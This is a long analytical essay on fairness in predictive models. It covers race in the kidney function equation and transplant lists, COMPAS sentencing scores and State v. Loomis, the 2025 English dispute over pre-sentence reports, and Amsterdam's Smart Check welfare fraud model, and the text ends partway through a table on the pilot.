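The number of donor kidneys stayed the same, so when the correction moved one candidate up the list, others moved down. Whether this was fair depends partly on how accurate the old estimates were. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) says the race-based calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants, and compared with an equation without race, it did. If the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, the correction gave them back waiting time they should have had. If it was accurate near a GFR of 20, the Black man in the example had healthier kidneys than the other man, and the correction moved him ahead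 of people who were sicker when they joined the list. There is too little evidence on people with such low GFRs to tell which is true.

A defender of the correction could also say that a GFR of 20 is a poor measure of need if one group's kidneys fail faster. Levey and colleagues mentioned faster progression of kidney disease among Black people as a possible reason why more of them reach kidney failure than the number with the disease would suggest. On that view, two people with the same GFR may need a transplant at different times.

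### Whether leaving out a predictor harms patients

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The economists Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani argued in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (2022) that removing race makes care worse for patients of every race. In their model, a doctor's only aim is the best expected result for the patient. An extra fact that helps predict illness can improve her choice of treatment but cannot worsen it, because she can always ignore that fact.

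Suppose a test is worth having only for people whose risk of a disease is above 2 percent, and two groups of equal size have risks of 1 and 5 percent. A doctor who ignores the groups estimates everyone's risk at 3 percent and tests them all, including the first group, for whom the test does more harm than good. If the risks are 1 and 2.5 percent, she estimates 1.75 percent and tests nobody, so the second group misses a test it needs. A doctor who takes the groups into account makes the right choice for both groups in each case.

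Manski and colleagues stressed that the argument holds even if race has no biological meaning, does not cause the disease, and predicts illness only because of poverty or discrimination. They also extended the model to cover the period before the patient sees the doctor, when social conditions make some people sicker than others. They concluded that society should address those conditions through prevention, and that the doctor should still use every available fact once the patient arrives.

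Their opponents rarely deny that race can improve a prediction. The economist Andrew Briggs, whom they quote, accepted that the best decisions use every fact associated with the outcome, but replied that "race is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal". Race stands in for many other causes, most of them probably social or economic. In the kidney equation it is a crude stand-in, because the multiplier puts everyone in one of two categories. Inker and colleagues also cite a study arguing that African Europeans need a lower multiplier than African Americans.

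In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) discuss a calculator that predicts a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. It predicted a lower chance for Black and Hispanic women, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance, and it steered more of them toward another cesarean. Chakradeo and colleagues objected that building such differences into a formula hides and legitimizes them. The calculator's makers removed race from it in 2021. Coots and colleagues note that the new version is about as accurate overall, but that its makers did not report its accuracy for each racial group.

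Both sides would prefer to measure the causes directly, and Manski and colleagues accept that this may make race unnecessary, as measuring cystatin C largely does for kidney function. The two sides disagree about what doctors should do in the meantime. The economists' argument is sound for the doctor they describe, who uses the prediction well and cares only about her patient. It leaves out any harm that using race might do outside the consultation, such as encouraging the belief that races differ by nature. Manski has asked his critics to show that the benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to patients' care.

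The harm of leaving race out may be small in some cases. Coots and colleagues built two models of diabetes risk from a survey of about 18,000 Americans, one with race and one without. The model without race was badly inaccurate for some groups, underestimating the risk of Asian patients and overestimating that of white patients. Yet the two models led to the same screening decision for 94 percent of people, and using race increased the overall benefit of screening by only about 0.2 percent. Most of the people whose decisions differed were close to the point where the benefits of screening equal its drawbacks, so they had little to gain or lose.

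Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found a similar result for a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a feverish young child. In 2022, its makers replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and the length of the fever. The new version detected infections at more equal rates in Black and other children. It changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly toward a catheter, and for 43 of 180 others, mostly away from one. But the expected value of the outcomes, on a scale where 1 is best, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The researchers based these values on treatment costs, so they may have missed harms that those costs don't reflect.

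### Accuracy and rationing

The diabetes result does not apply to transplants. People close to the screening threshold lose little if a model misclassifies them, but a kidney patient whose eGFR is 21 instead of 20 may lose a year of waiting time. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) attribute the difference to whose interests a prediction serves.

In many medical decisions, the doctor and the patient both want the prediction to be accurate. For example, a cancer patient considering a harsh treatment gains nothing from an estimate that is too high or too low. Paulus and Kent call such predictions "non-polar". They think that fairness between groups is not really at issue in these cases, and that including race helps everyone if it improves the prediction beyond what the other facts allow.

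A prediction is "polar" if the person being assessed always prefers one end of the scale. People want a high place in the queue when a hospital is rationing organs or intensive care beds, and a low score when officials are deciding whom to quarantine or investigate for child abuse. Their interests conflict with the decision-maker's, as loan applicants' do, and using race raises the same worries as it does in lending.

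Doctors use eGFR both to decide who can join the transplant list and to set drug doses. A low estimate helps a patient who wants a transplant, but an estimate that is too low can deprive a patient of a useful medicine. Manski and colleagues cite research showing that more Black patients received metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors withhold when kidney function is poor, after laboratories began to adjust for race. Other researchers have warned that dropping the adjustment may lead doctors to reduce Black patients' chemotherapy or reject more Black people who offer to donate a kidney. The 2021 equation therefore helps some Black patients join the transplant list but may harm others, or the same patients when they need other treatment.

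Coots and colleagues concluded that officials who want more Black patients to receive transplants should say so and change the allocation rules, rather than rely on an equation that underestimates their kidney function. An advantage of this approach is that it wouldn't affect drug doses. Their argument is less persuasive as a defense of the 2009 equation, which they called largely accurate, because that equation also favored one group relative to the other. A hospital could in theory use one equation for doses and another for the waiting list, but it would then tell a patient he has two different levels of kidney function.

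### Risk and the reference group

Paulus and Kent point out that a person's risk cannot be measured directly, as blood pressure can. A model, like an insurer, has to calculate it from how often the outcome occurred among other people who share certain features with the patient. These people are the reference group, and choosing different features can give the same patient a very different risk. Paulus and Kent note that this resembles prejudice, which also judges people by the groups they belong to.

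For example, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for bowel cancer. The cancer returned within three years in 11.2 percent of all the patients, 9.5 percent of the white patients and 13.8 percent of the Black patients. A doctor who knew nothing else about a Black patient would estimate the risk at 11.2 percent using the rate for all patients and 13.8 percent using the rate for Black patients.

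The researchers built several models from facts such as age and tumor stage, and compared the predictions with what happened. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread out as widely as the real risks. Without race, the slope was 1.00 for all patients together but 1.51 for Black patients. The predictions for Black patients therefore tended to be too close together, too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. When the researchers added race, the slope for Black patients improved to 1.09.

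The model without race also missed more recurrences among minority patients. If doctors closely monitored everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5 percent, they would overlook 12 percent of the Hispanic patients whose cancer returned and 3.1 percent of the white ones. Adding race changed these figures to 9.2 and 7.9 percent.

On other measures, adding race made the model worse for some groups. The share of patients without a recurrence whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 64 to 82 percent among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and fell from 69 to 64 percent among white patients. Khor and colleagues also calculated a net benefit, which weighs the recurrences caught against the unnecessary monitoring. Adding race improved it for Asian and Hispanic patients but slightly reduced it for Black and white patients. The study supports the claim that a model without race can be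 less accurate for minorities, but it doesn't show that adding race helps every group.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Paulus and Kent give the example of a test that flags 80 percent of the people who will have an outcome and clears 80 percent of those who won't. In a group where 20 percent will have the outcome, half of the people it flags will have it. In a group where 30 percent will, the share is 63 percent. The test has the same error rates in both groups, but a positive result means something different in each. Adjusting the test so that a positive result means the same thing in both groups would make the error rates differ.

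A closer match does not always give a better prediction. Khor and colleagues also built a separate model for each racial group, so that Black patients were compared only with other Black patients. These models had lower overall accuracy than the single model that included race, probably because each was trained on far fewer people. There were 554 Black patients and 490 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Matching patients more closely usually leaves a smaller reference group.

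The 2021 kidney equation also depends on its reference group. It averages over everyone in the data, of whom 31.5 percent were Black. When Inker and colleagues varied that share from 0 to 100 percent, the errors for each group changed but the gap between the groups did not. The share of Black volunteers in a few old studies therefore helps determine whether a patient's eGFR is above or below 20.

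A clinic can measure GFR in an individual patient, unlike the risk of cancer. A patient close to the threshold can ask for the measurement, which requires an injection and hours of tests, and the transplant network accepts the result in place of an estimate.

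## Sentencing: whether age, sex and background make offenders different

A judge cannot measure whether an offender will commit another crime, so many American courts use risk scores, which predict reoffending from the records of other people who share certain characteristics with the offender. Courts in at least twenty states were using these scores in some or all sentencing when Starr (2014) criticized the practice in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*.

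The facts a judge needs depend on why the state punishes. If the aim is to give offenders what they deserve, the judge looks at the crime and how far the offender was to blame, but if the aim is to prevent crime, the judge looks at whatever predicts it. Most courts try to serve both aims in one sentence, even though the two require different facts.

| Fact about the offender | If sentences follow desert | If sentences follow risk |
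|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the crime | The main consideration | Most scores omit it |
| Past crimes | Usually count against the offender | Count against the offender |
| Youth | Counts in the offender's favor | Counts against the offender |
| Mental illness | Counts in the offender's favor | Often counts against the offender |
| Being male | Irrelevant | Counts against the offender in many scores |
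| Unemployment or little schooling | Irrelevant, or counts in the offender's favor | Counts against the offender in many scores |

Missouri's score, as Starr describes it, ran from −8 for the worst prospects to 7 for the best. An offender under 22 scored three points lower than one over 45, and an unemployed high school dropout scored three points lower than a graduate with a job. Having served time in prison lowered the score by one point. The type and seriousness of the crime did not affect it. A jobless dropout of 20 therefore scored six points lower than a working graduate of 50 with the same record, even if the graduate had committed the worse crime.

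Youth is the hardest fact to weigh because the impulsiveness and weakness under peer pressure that reduce young people's blame also make them more likely to commit another crime. The US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juveniles in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), reasoning that they are less to blame than adults and more likely to reform. Many states also show leniency to people in their early twenties. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) cites a review of about 60 studies of how age affected sentences. Older offenders received longer sentences in 40 percent of the studies, and younger offenders did in more than half.

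### How much of a COMPAS score is age

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS and keeps its formula secret. Stevenson and Slobogin tried to work out what drives the COMPAS violence score, using the records of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. They calculated how much of the variation in scores each fact about a defendant could explain.

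| Facts used | Variation in the violence score explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57 percent |
| Current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior imprisonment | about 20 percent |
| Sex and race | 10 percent |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68 percent |
| All seven facts | 72 percent |

The shares overlap because the facts are correlated. After accounting for the other six facts, age explained a further 48 percent of the variation.

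Stevenson and Slobogin also report that 18-year-olds scored twice as high on average as 40-year-olds, but this ratio is less solid. The original scores were negative, so the researchers added five points to each to make them positive, and adding a different number would have changed the ratio. The 57 percent figure doesn't have this problem, but it has other limits. Part of age's apparent effect may come from facts missing from the records, such as unemployment, though a young defendant gets the high score either way. In COMPAS's separate score for reoffending of any kind, age explained only 27 percent. A score can also depend heavily on age and still be accurate, because violent crime falls steeply as people get older.

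Stevenson and Slobogin worry mainly that judges cannot see which factors produced a score. They imagine James, who is 18 and faces a charge of marijuana possession, with another such charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40 and faces a charge of aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. The two could easily get the same violence score, James mostly for his age and Carl mostly for his record, and the score might be accurate for both.

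A judge may read the label "high risk of violence" as a comment on character. That would be fair to Carl, but it would treat James's youth as a sign of bad character, when the law treats it as a reason to blame him less. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that youth may both raise an offender's risk and lower his blame, but they deny that it can ever raise his blame.

One proposal is to tell the judge which three facts contributed most to each score. This would be inexpensive, and judges seem to need it. In a survey of judges in Virginia, which has used risk scores in sentencing since 1994, only 29 percent said they were "very familiar" with the state's tool. The proposal would let judges separate risk from blame, but a judge who learned that an offender's score came from his age would still have to decide whether to keep him in prison longer because of it.

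Kokott's defense of age in insurance pricing, that everyone passes through every age, does little to justify using age in sentencing. A man who spends an extra year in prison at 19 because of his age can offset that year only if he commits another crime at, say, 45 and receives a shorter sentence because he is older.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on such a score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterward, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges.

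The court's background report on Loomis included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk for pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violence. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported that the judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the "risk assessment tools", and sentenced him to six years in prison.

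Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process. He said he could not check its accuracy because the formula was secret, and that his sentence was not an individual one because the score came from data about groups. He also objected that the score took his sex into account, although judges may not base a sentence on sex.

Neither the parties nor the court knew exactly how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought the formula counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the formula was the same for everyone, but that officials then compared each offender with others of the same sex. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average. Loomis argued that a true average did not justify using sex in sentencing, and cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. Oklahoma had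 shown that police arrested 2 percent of young men for drunk driving and 0.18 percent of young women.

The Wisconsin justices set *Craig* aside because it concerned equal protection, a claim Loomis had not made. They reasoned that a tool that ignores sex "will misclassify both genders", so including sex makes the scores more accurate, which serves both defendants and the justice system. They added that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex. All the justices agreed on the result.

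The accuracy argument resembles Chief Justice Burger's defense of sex-based pension charges in *Manhart*. It is a good argument on behalf of women, because a formula that ignored sex would overstate their risk, but it is a weaker reply to Loomis. If COMPAS worked as he believed, including sex raised his score, and the extra accuracy benefited other defendants rather than him.

The court limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in the supervision decision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence without the score. Any report containing a score must include warnings that the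 formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that they had not yet been tested on Wisconsin's population.

These limits are hard to apply. For many offenders, the alternative to supervision in the community is prison, so a judge who uses the score to help decide on supervision is also using it to help decide on prison. The court let the sentence stand largely because the judge said afterward that he would have imposed the same one without the score. That may well have been true, given Loomis's record, but a defendant would struggle to disprove such a claim.

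One justice wrote separately to insist that a judge may consider a score but not rely on it. Another complained that the lawyers had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked, and that the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The opinion also mentioned an analysis of Broward County scores by the news organization ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Research that Stevenson and Slobogin cite shows that risk scores face the same conflict as the medical tests Paulus and Kent described, between having equal error rates across groups and having a score mean the same thing for each group.

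### Starr's objection and the case for risk scores

Starr had made the equal protection argument that Loomis left out. She objects to longer sentences for being male or poor, having a troubled family, or living in a bad neighborhood. She does not object to every prediction of risk, and accepts that judges may consider an offender's past and present crimes. The questionnaires for the two leading commercial scores covered neighborhood crime and parents' criminal records as well as facts such as age and employment. COMPAS also covered high school grades.

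On sex, Starr relies on *Craig* and similar rulings, which she reads as forbidding officials to infer how one person will behave from a statistic about men or women. On poverty, she relies on *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956), which stopped the state from denying a defendant an appeal because he could not pay for a transcript of his trial. *Griffin* is a less direct precedent, because charging someone for a document differs from treating unemployment as evidence of future behavior. She argues that adding prison time because someone is poor also makes justice depend on money.

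Her other objections are about evidence. A score may be a fairly precise estimate of a group's average reoffending rate and still be a poor guide to any one member. The scores also estimate only how likely an offender is to reoffend, but a judge choosing between two years and five needs to know how the extra three would change his behavior. A high-risk offender might be no less dangerous after five years than after two, although he could not commit crimes outside prison during the extra three.

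Some defenders say that risk scores are harmless because they only give the judge information. Starr tested this claim in a small experiment. Participants chose sentences for two defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime, and half of the participants also saw risk scores. Those without scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more to blame, while those with scores gave it to the one with the higher risk. The result is tentative because the participants were not judges deciding real cases, but it suggests that scores can shift sentences away from what defendants deserve, even when nobody tells the reader to follow them.

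Michael Marcus, an Oregon judge who promoted risk-based sentencing, defended it in 2009 on grounds of equality. "We are not treating like offenders alike", he wrote, if we ignore facts that make them "quite unalike in risk". The commentary to the revised Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws, points out that judges and prosecutors predict reoffending every day, mostly by intuition, and says that statistical predictions have proved better. It accepts that many predictions of violence are wrong, but argues that a court that ignores a reasonably accurate prediction knowingly allows crimes it could have prevented.

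Starr answered that studies comparing statistics with human judgment had mixed results on reoffending, and that most had tested tools unlike the ones judges were using. Many supporters also hope the scores will mainly keep low-risk people out of prison, but leniency for one group can leave another worse off by comparison. A study of Virginia's score, which selects people for alternatives to prison, acknowledged that young men had great difficulty qualifying.

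Marcus's argument holds if prevention should affect sentences, as Starr accepts to some extent. It fails if only blame should count, because offenders who differ only in risk are then alike. Much of the disagreement between Marcus and Starr is about how much accuracy a risk score would lose without the disputed facts, which is a factual question. Starr reads the research as showing that the loss would be small.

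John Monahan, who defends risk prediction in other settings, such as the confinement of dangerous psychiatric patients, proposed that sentencing scores should use only facts that also bear on blame, which in practice means past and present crimes. This would remove every row of the first table in which desert and risk conflict, but the scores would no longer reflect some real differences in risk. For example, Carl would score well above James, although the two may be equally likely to commit a violent crime.

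### Who needs a pre-sentence report in England and Wales

In 2025, British politicians and judges agreed that ethnicity should not affect an offender's sentence, but disagreed about whether it may affect how much a judge finds out about the offender before sentencing.

The Sentencing Council writes the guidelines that courts in England and Wales must follow unless justice requires otherwise. It is an independent body, and judges hold eight of its fourteen seats. On March 5, 2025, it published a new guideline on community and prison sentences, due to take effect on April 1. One part covered pre-sentence reports, in which a probation officer assesses the causes of an offender's behavior, the offender's circumstances and the risk to others. By law, a judge considering a community or prison sentence must obtain a report unless the judge considers it unnecessary.

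Under the guideline, a pre-sentence report would "normally be considered necessary" for offenders in certain groups. According to the Sentencing Academy's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025), these included women, young adults, pregnant women, people caring for dependent relatives, victims of domestic abuse, people with serious illnesses, anyone facing a first prison sentence or one of two years or less, and people from an ethnic, cultural or faith minority. The list was not exhaustive, and a judge could order a report for anyone else or decide against one for someone on it.

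Lord Justice William Davis, who chaired the Council, gave its reasons in a letter to the justice minister, the Lord Chancellor. Davis (2025) wrote in *Imposition Guideline* that offenders from some ethnic minorities are more likely than white offenders to go straight to prison for certain crimes. The causes are unclear, but the Council thought fuller information might reduce the difference. Judges may also know less about the lives of people from minority cultures and faiths, and cannot tell whether an offender's background is relevant until they know what it is. More generally, the Council had evidence that judges often thought they knew enough when they did not. Davis mentioned appeals by pregnant offenders and sole carers of young children whom judges had sentenced without a report.

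The opposition objected first. Its justice spokesman, the shadow Lord Chancellor, told Parliament that the guideline would make prison less likely for members of minorities, and called it a "two-tier approach to sentencing". The Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, made a more careful case, accepting that the difference in sentences was real and that the government had a duty to address it. But in *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline*, Mahmood (2025) argued that encouraging judges to order reports for one named group and not another was itself unequal treatment and risked destroying public confidence in the courts. She wrote that a Muslim woman like her was safer when the law treated her no differently from anyone else. She also thought that nobody understood the causes of the difference in sentences and that elected politicians should decide how to respond to it. She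 asked the Council to remove the whole list.

The Council refused. In a second letter, *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline*, Davis (2025) pointed out that a report gives the judge information and "will not determine the sentence". The report often does not help the offender. A probation officer may tell the court that the offender does not understand the harm he did to his victim, and the judge may then think him more to blame or more dangerous. Davis agreed that a guideline that made prison less likely for someone simply because of their ethnicity would deserve the criticism.

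Davis was right that the guideline contained no such instruction, but who gets a report still matters. He wrote that in some appeals involving pregnant women and carers, the result would have been different if the judge had seen a report. The Council listed minorities because it hoped that reports would help to reduce a difference in sentences, which they can do only if they sometimes change a sentence. The opposition was wrong to treat a report as a discount, but the Council was not quite right when it sometimes wrote as if a report could not be an advantage.

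Suppose two men of 40, one white and one Black, have committed the same burglary. Both have been to prison before and face about three years, and neither fits any other group on the list. Under the guideline, a report would normally be necessary for the Black man, while the white man would get one only if the judge saw a particular need for it. *Two Tier Justice* (2025), a paper by the think tank Policy Exchange, complained that white or male offenders would have to fit into some other group. Many would have done so, since the list covered anyone facing a first prison sentence or a short one, but the guideline did treat the rest differently.

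Mahmood considered the men alike because they had committed the same crime and stood before the same court. The Council thought they might differ in how much the judge already knew about their lives, and it treated ethnicity as a proxy for that difference. The proxy is inexact, because the judge may know the Black man's background well and know nothing about the white man's.

Starr's warning that information is never just information also applies to pre-sentence reports. But a risk score uses facts about a group to predict what a member of it will do, whereas the Council used group membership to decide which offenders the court should find out more about, and each report then describes one person. Someone could therefore consistently reject COMPAS and support the Council's list, or reject both.

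### The Act and what it left in place

The government published a bill on April 1, 2025, the day the guideline had been due to take effect. It became the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act on June 19 and came into force the next day. The UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025) bars guidelines on when to order a pre-sentence report from containing any rule "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender", which "include, in particular", race, religion or belief, and cultural background. Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* (2025) shows that the House of Lords made no changes to the bill.

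The phrase "in particular" makes the rule much wider than the dispute that produced it. The Sentencing Academy concluded that the rule would also remove young adults, women, pregnant offenders, carers, people with disabilities and victims of abuse or trafficking from the list. Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* records a proposal in the Lords to replace the vague term with the protected characteristics that British equality law already defines. That would have been clearer, but it would still have excluded pregnancy, age and sex, which are all protected characteristics.

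The Act restricts only guidelines, so a judge may still order a pre-sentence report for anyone, and the general duty to obtain one is unchanged. The government's fact sheet, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-Sentence Reports) Bill* (2025), says that guidelines may still tell courts to consider an offender's "personal circumstances". It also says that the Act does not affect a 2024 ruling in which the Court of Appeal called reports desirable for women who are pregnant or have recently given birth. However, the Council may not single out pregnant women in a guideline on reports.

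Other guidelines may still mention ethnicity. When the bill appeared, the guideline on supplying drugs included a warning to judges that a higher proportion of Black and Asian offenders than of white offenders received immediate prison sentences, and referred them to a handbook on equal treatment. The Sentencing Academy wondered whether judges would still feel free to follow such advice. The charity Working Chance, in its response to the Act, *A step backward* (2025), feared that courts would now sentence people without knowing enough about them.

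The same fact sheet cites evidence that reports are useful whoever the offender is. In 2016, 80 percent of people with a "fast delivery" report completed their court orders, compared with 73 percent of similar people without a report. For spoken reports, the figures were 73 and 68 percent. The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see, but the results fit Mahmood's view that the better remedy was more reports for everyone. She had promised to expand the probation service so that it could write them.

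After the bill passed, the Sentencing Council announced changes to its guidelines in *Amendments to be made to sentencing guidelines* (2025). The Act did not require the Council to drop the guideline's general test, which Mahmood had welcomed. Under that test, a report is necessary whenever the court would benefit from an assessment of the offender's dangerousness, the causes of the behavior or the offender's circumstances. The judge would apply this test to both burglars in the example.

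The Sentencing Act 2026 has since changed how a report can help people facing short sentences. Courts must now normally suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less, so offenders stay out of prison unless they break the conditions. Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) lists exceptions for breach of a court order, significant risk of harm to an individual, and exceptional circumstances. The rule applies to people convicted on or after March 22, 2026, and courts must still follow the requirements on reports, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Sentencing Act 2026* (2026).

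A report could still persuade a judge to choose 12 months instead of 15, which would now usually keep the offender out of prison. But once a judge has settled on a short sentence, it is normally suspended, and a report that reveals a danger to someone is a reason not to suspend it. For offenders facing short sentences, more information may now make prison more likely.

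## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The Sentencing Council wanted judges to find out more about certain offenders, partly in the hope of helping them. Amsterdam's welfare department also had to choose whom to look at more closely, but its investigations burdened the people chosen. When a resident applies for benefits, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to investigators if it seems doubtful. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit the applicant's home unannounced. The applicant may also wait longer for money. According to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

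In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters its code, but European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article, contains the interviews.

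Officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that counted education, neighborhood, parenthood and sex as risk factors. The city wanted its new model to send fewer people to investigators, and it wanted investigators to find problems in a larger share of those cases. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

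### Fifteen facts about an applicant

Smart Check used 15 facts, including whether the person had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses they had on file. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, also mentions income and housing. The model turned these facts into a risk score and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether the case merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefits. Unlike COMPAS, the model let officials see how much each fact had contributed to a score.

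The designers left out nationality, sex and other traits that discrimination law protects, because they expected these to lead to bias. They also avoided likely proxies for them, such as postal codes. This fitted the city's general guidance in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which attributes many biases to models that use sensitive information such as age or gender.

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which could mean fraud or an honest mistake that would later leave the applicant in debt to the city. It learned this from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff had labeled them partly by subjective judgment.

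### The first test

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

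"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things, and Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among people whose applications were in order, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among people flagged, share whose applications were in order | 39.6% | 33.3% |

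Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and it rejected the fourth as too focused on the model's efficiency. A lawyer might well prefer the fourth, since unequal values on it mean that a flag is weaker evidence against one group than against the other.

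The city's measure also has a weakness, because the city could have met it while non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15 of every 100 people in each group. Only 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants had their papers in order, so each of them would have had a 38 percent risk of being wrongly flagged. For the 53 Dutch applicants with their papers in order, the risk would have been 28 percent.

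### Why leaving out nationality was not enough

In deciding whom to investigate, two applicants whose papers are in order are similarly situated. Such applicants had a 44 percent chance of being flagged by the first model if they were foreign and 26 percent if they were Dutch, although the model had no information about nationality. This is partly because the remaining facts can be proxies, as with the lender's zones. People who moved to a country as adults may differ from those born there in their assets, addresses and benefits history.

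The training data could also be biased. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model learns the prejudices in the old decisions it is trained on. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud. The city checked its caseworkers, which few governments do before they introduce a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

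This may help explain why the model erred in the other direction. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion, investigators would have cleared more of them. The Dutch would then look more honest in the records than they were, and a model trained on those records would treat anything associated with a foreign nationality as a warning sign. This explanation is only a possibility, but it shows how a model could reverse a human bias as well as copy it.

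The records were also unrepresentative, because the city had records of full investigations only for people whom somebody already suspected. More than half of the past cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of people in practice. The city could not know how many other people had made the same mistakes unnoticed, so it could not check whether the people its staff had flagged really differed from those they had let through.

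### Reweighting the records

The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others as the model learned. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation.

For example, suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom merited investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as five-sixths of a case, both groups have 50 cases that merited investigation. Counting each of the other 60 Western applicants as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases gives each group 50 that did not. A fact that predicted which cases merited investigation only because it correlates with nationality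 then no longer does so. The analysts needed to know each person's nationality to do this, just as an insurer needs to record sex to remove its influence from prices.

Reweighting the records makes sense only if the difference between 40 and 60 percent comes from how the city gathered them, or if the model should ignore the difference even if it is real.

On the test applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, as intended. Internal tests also found it 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap on the fourth measure grew, so a flag was now even less reliable for one group than for the other. The bias against full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, also increased. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

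As with medical tests and risk scores, an imperfect model cannot equalize every measure when the groups differ, but a more accurate one could narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstated the problem a little when it compared it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. Smart Check's designers were trying to fix one gap using the same 15 facts, which made it much harder to avoid widening others.

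### The pilot

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The errors reversed direction again.

| Who chose the cases | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, test applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test applications | Roughly equal | Men |
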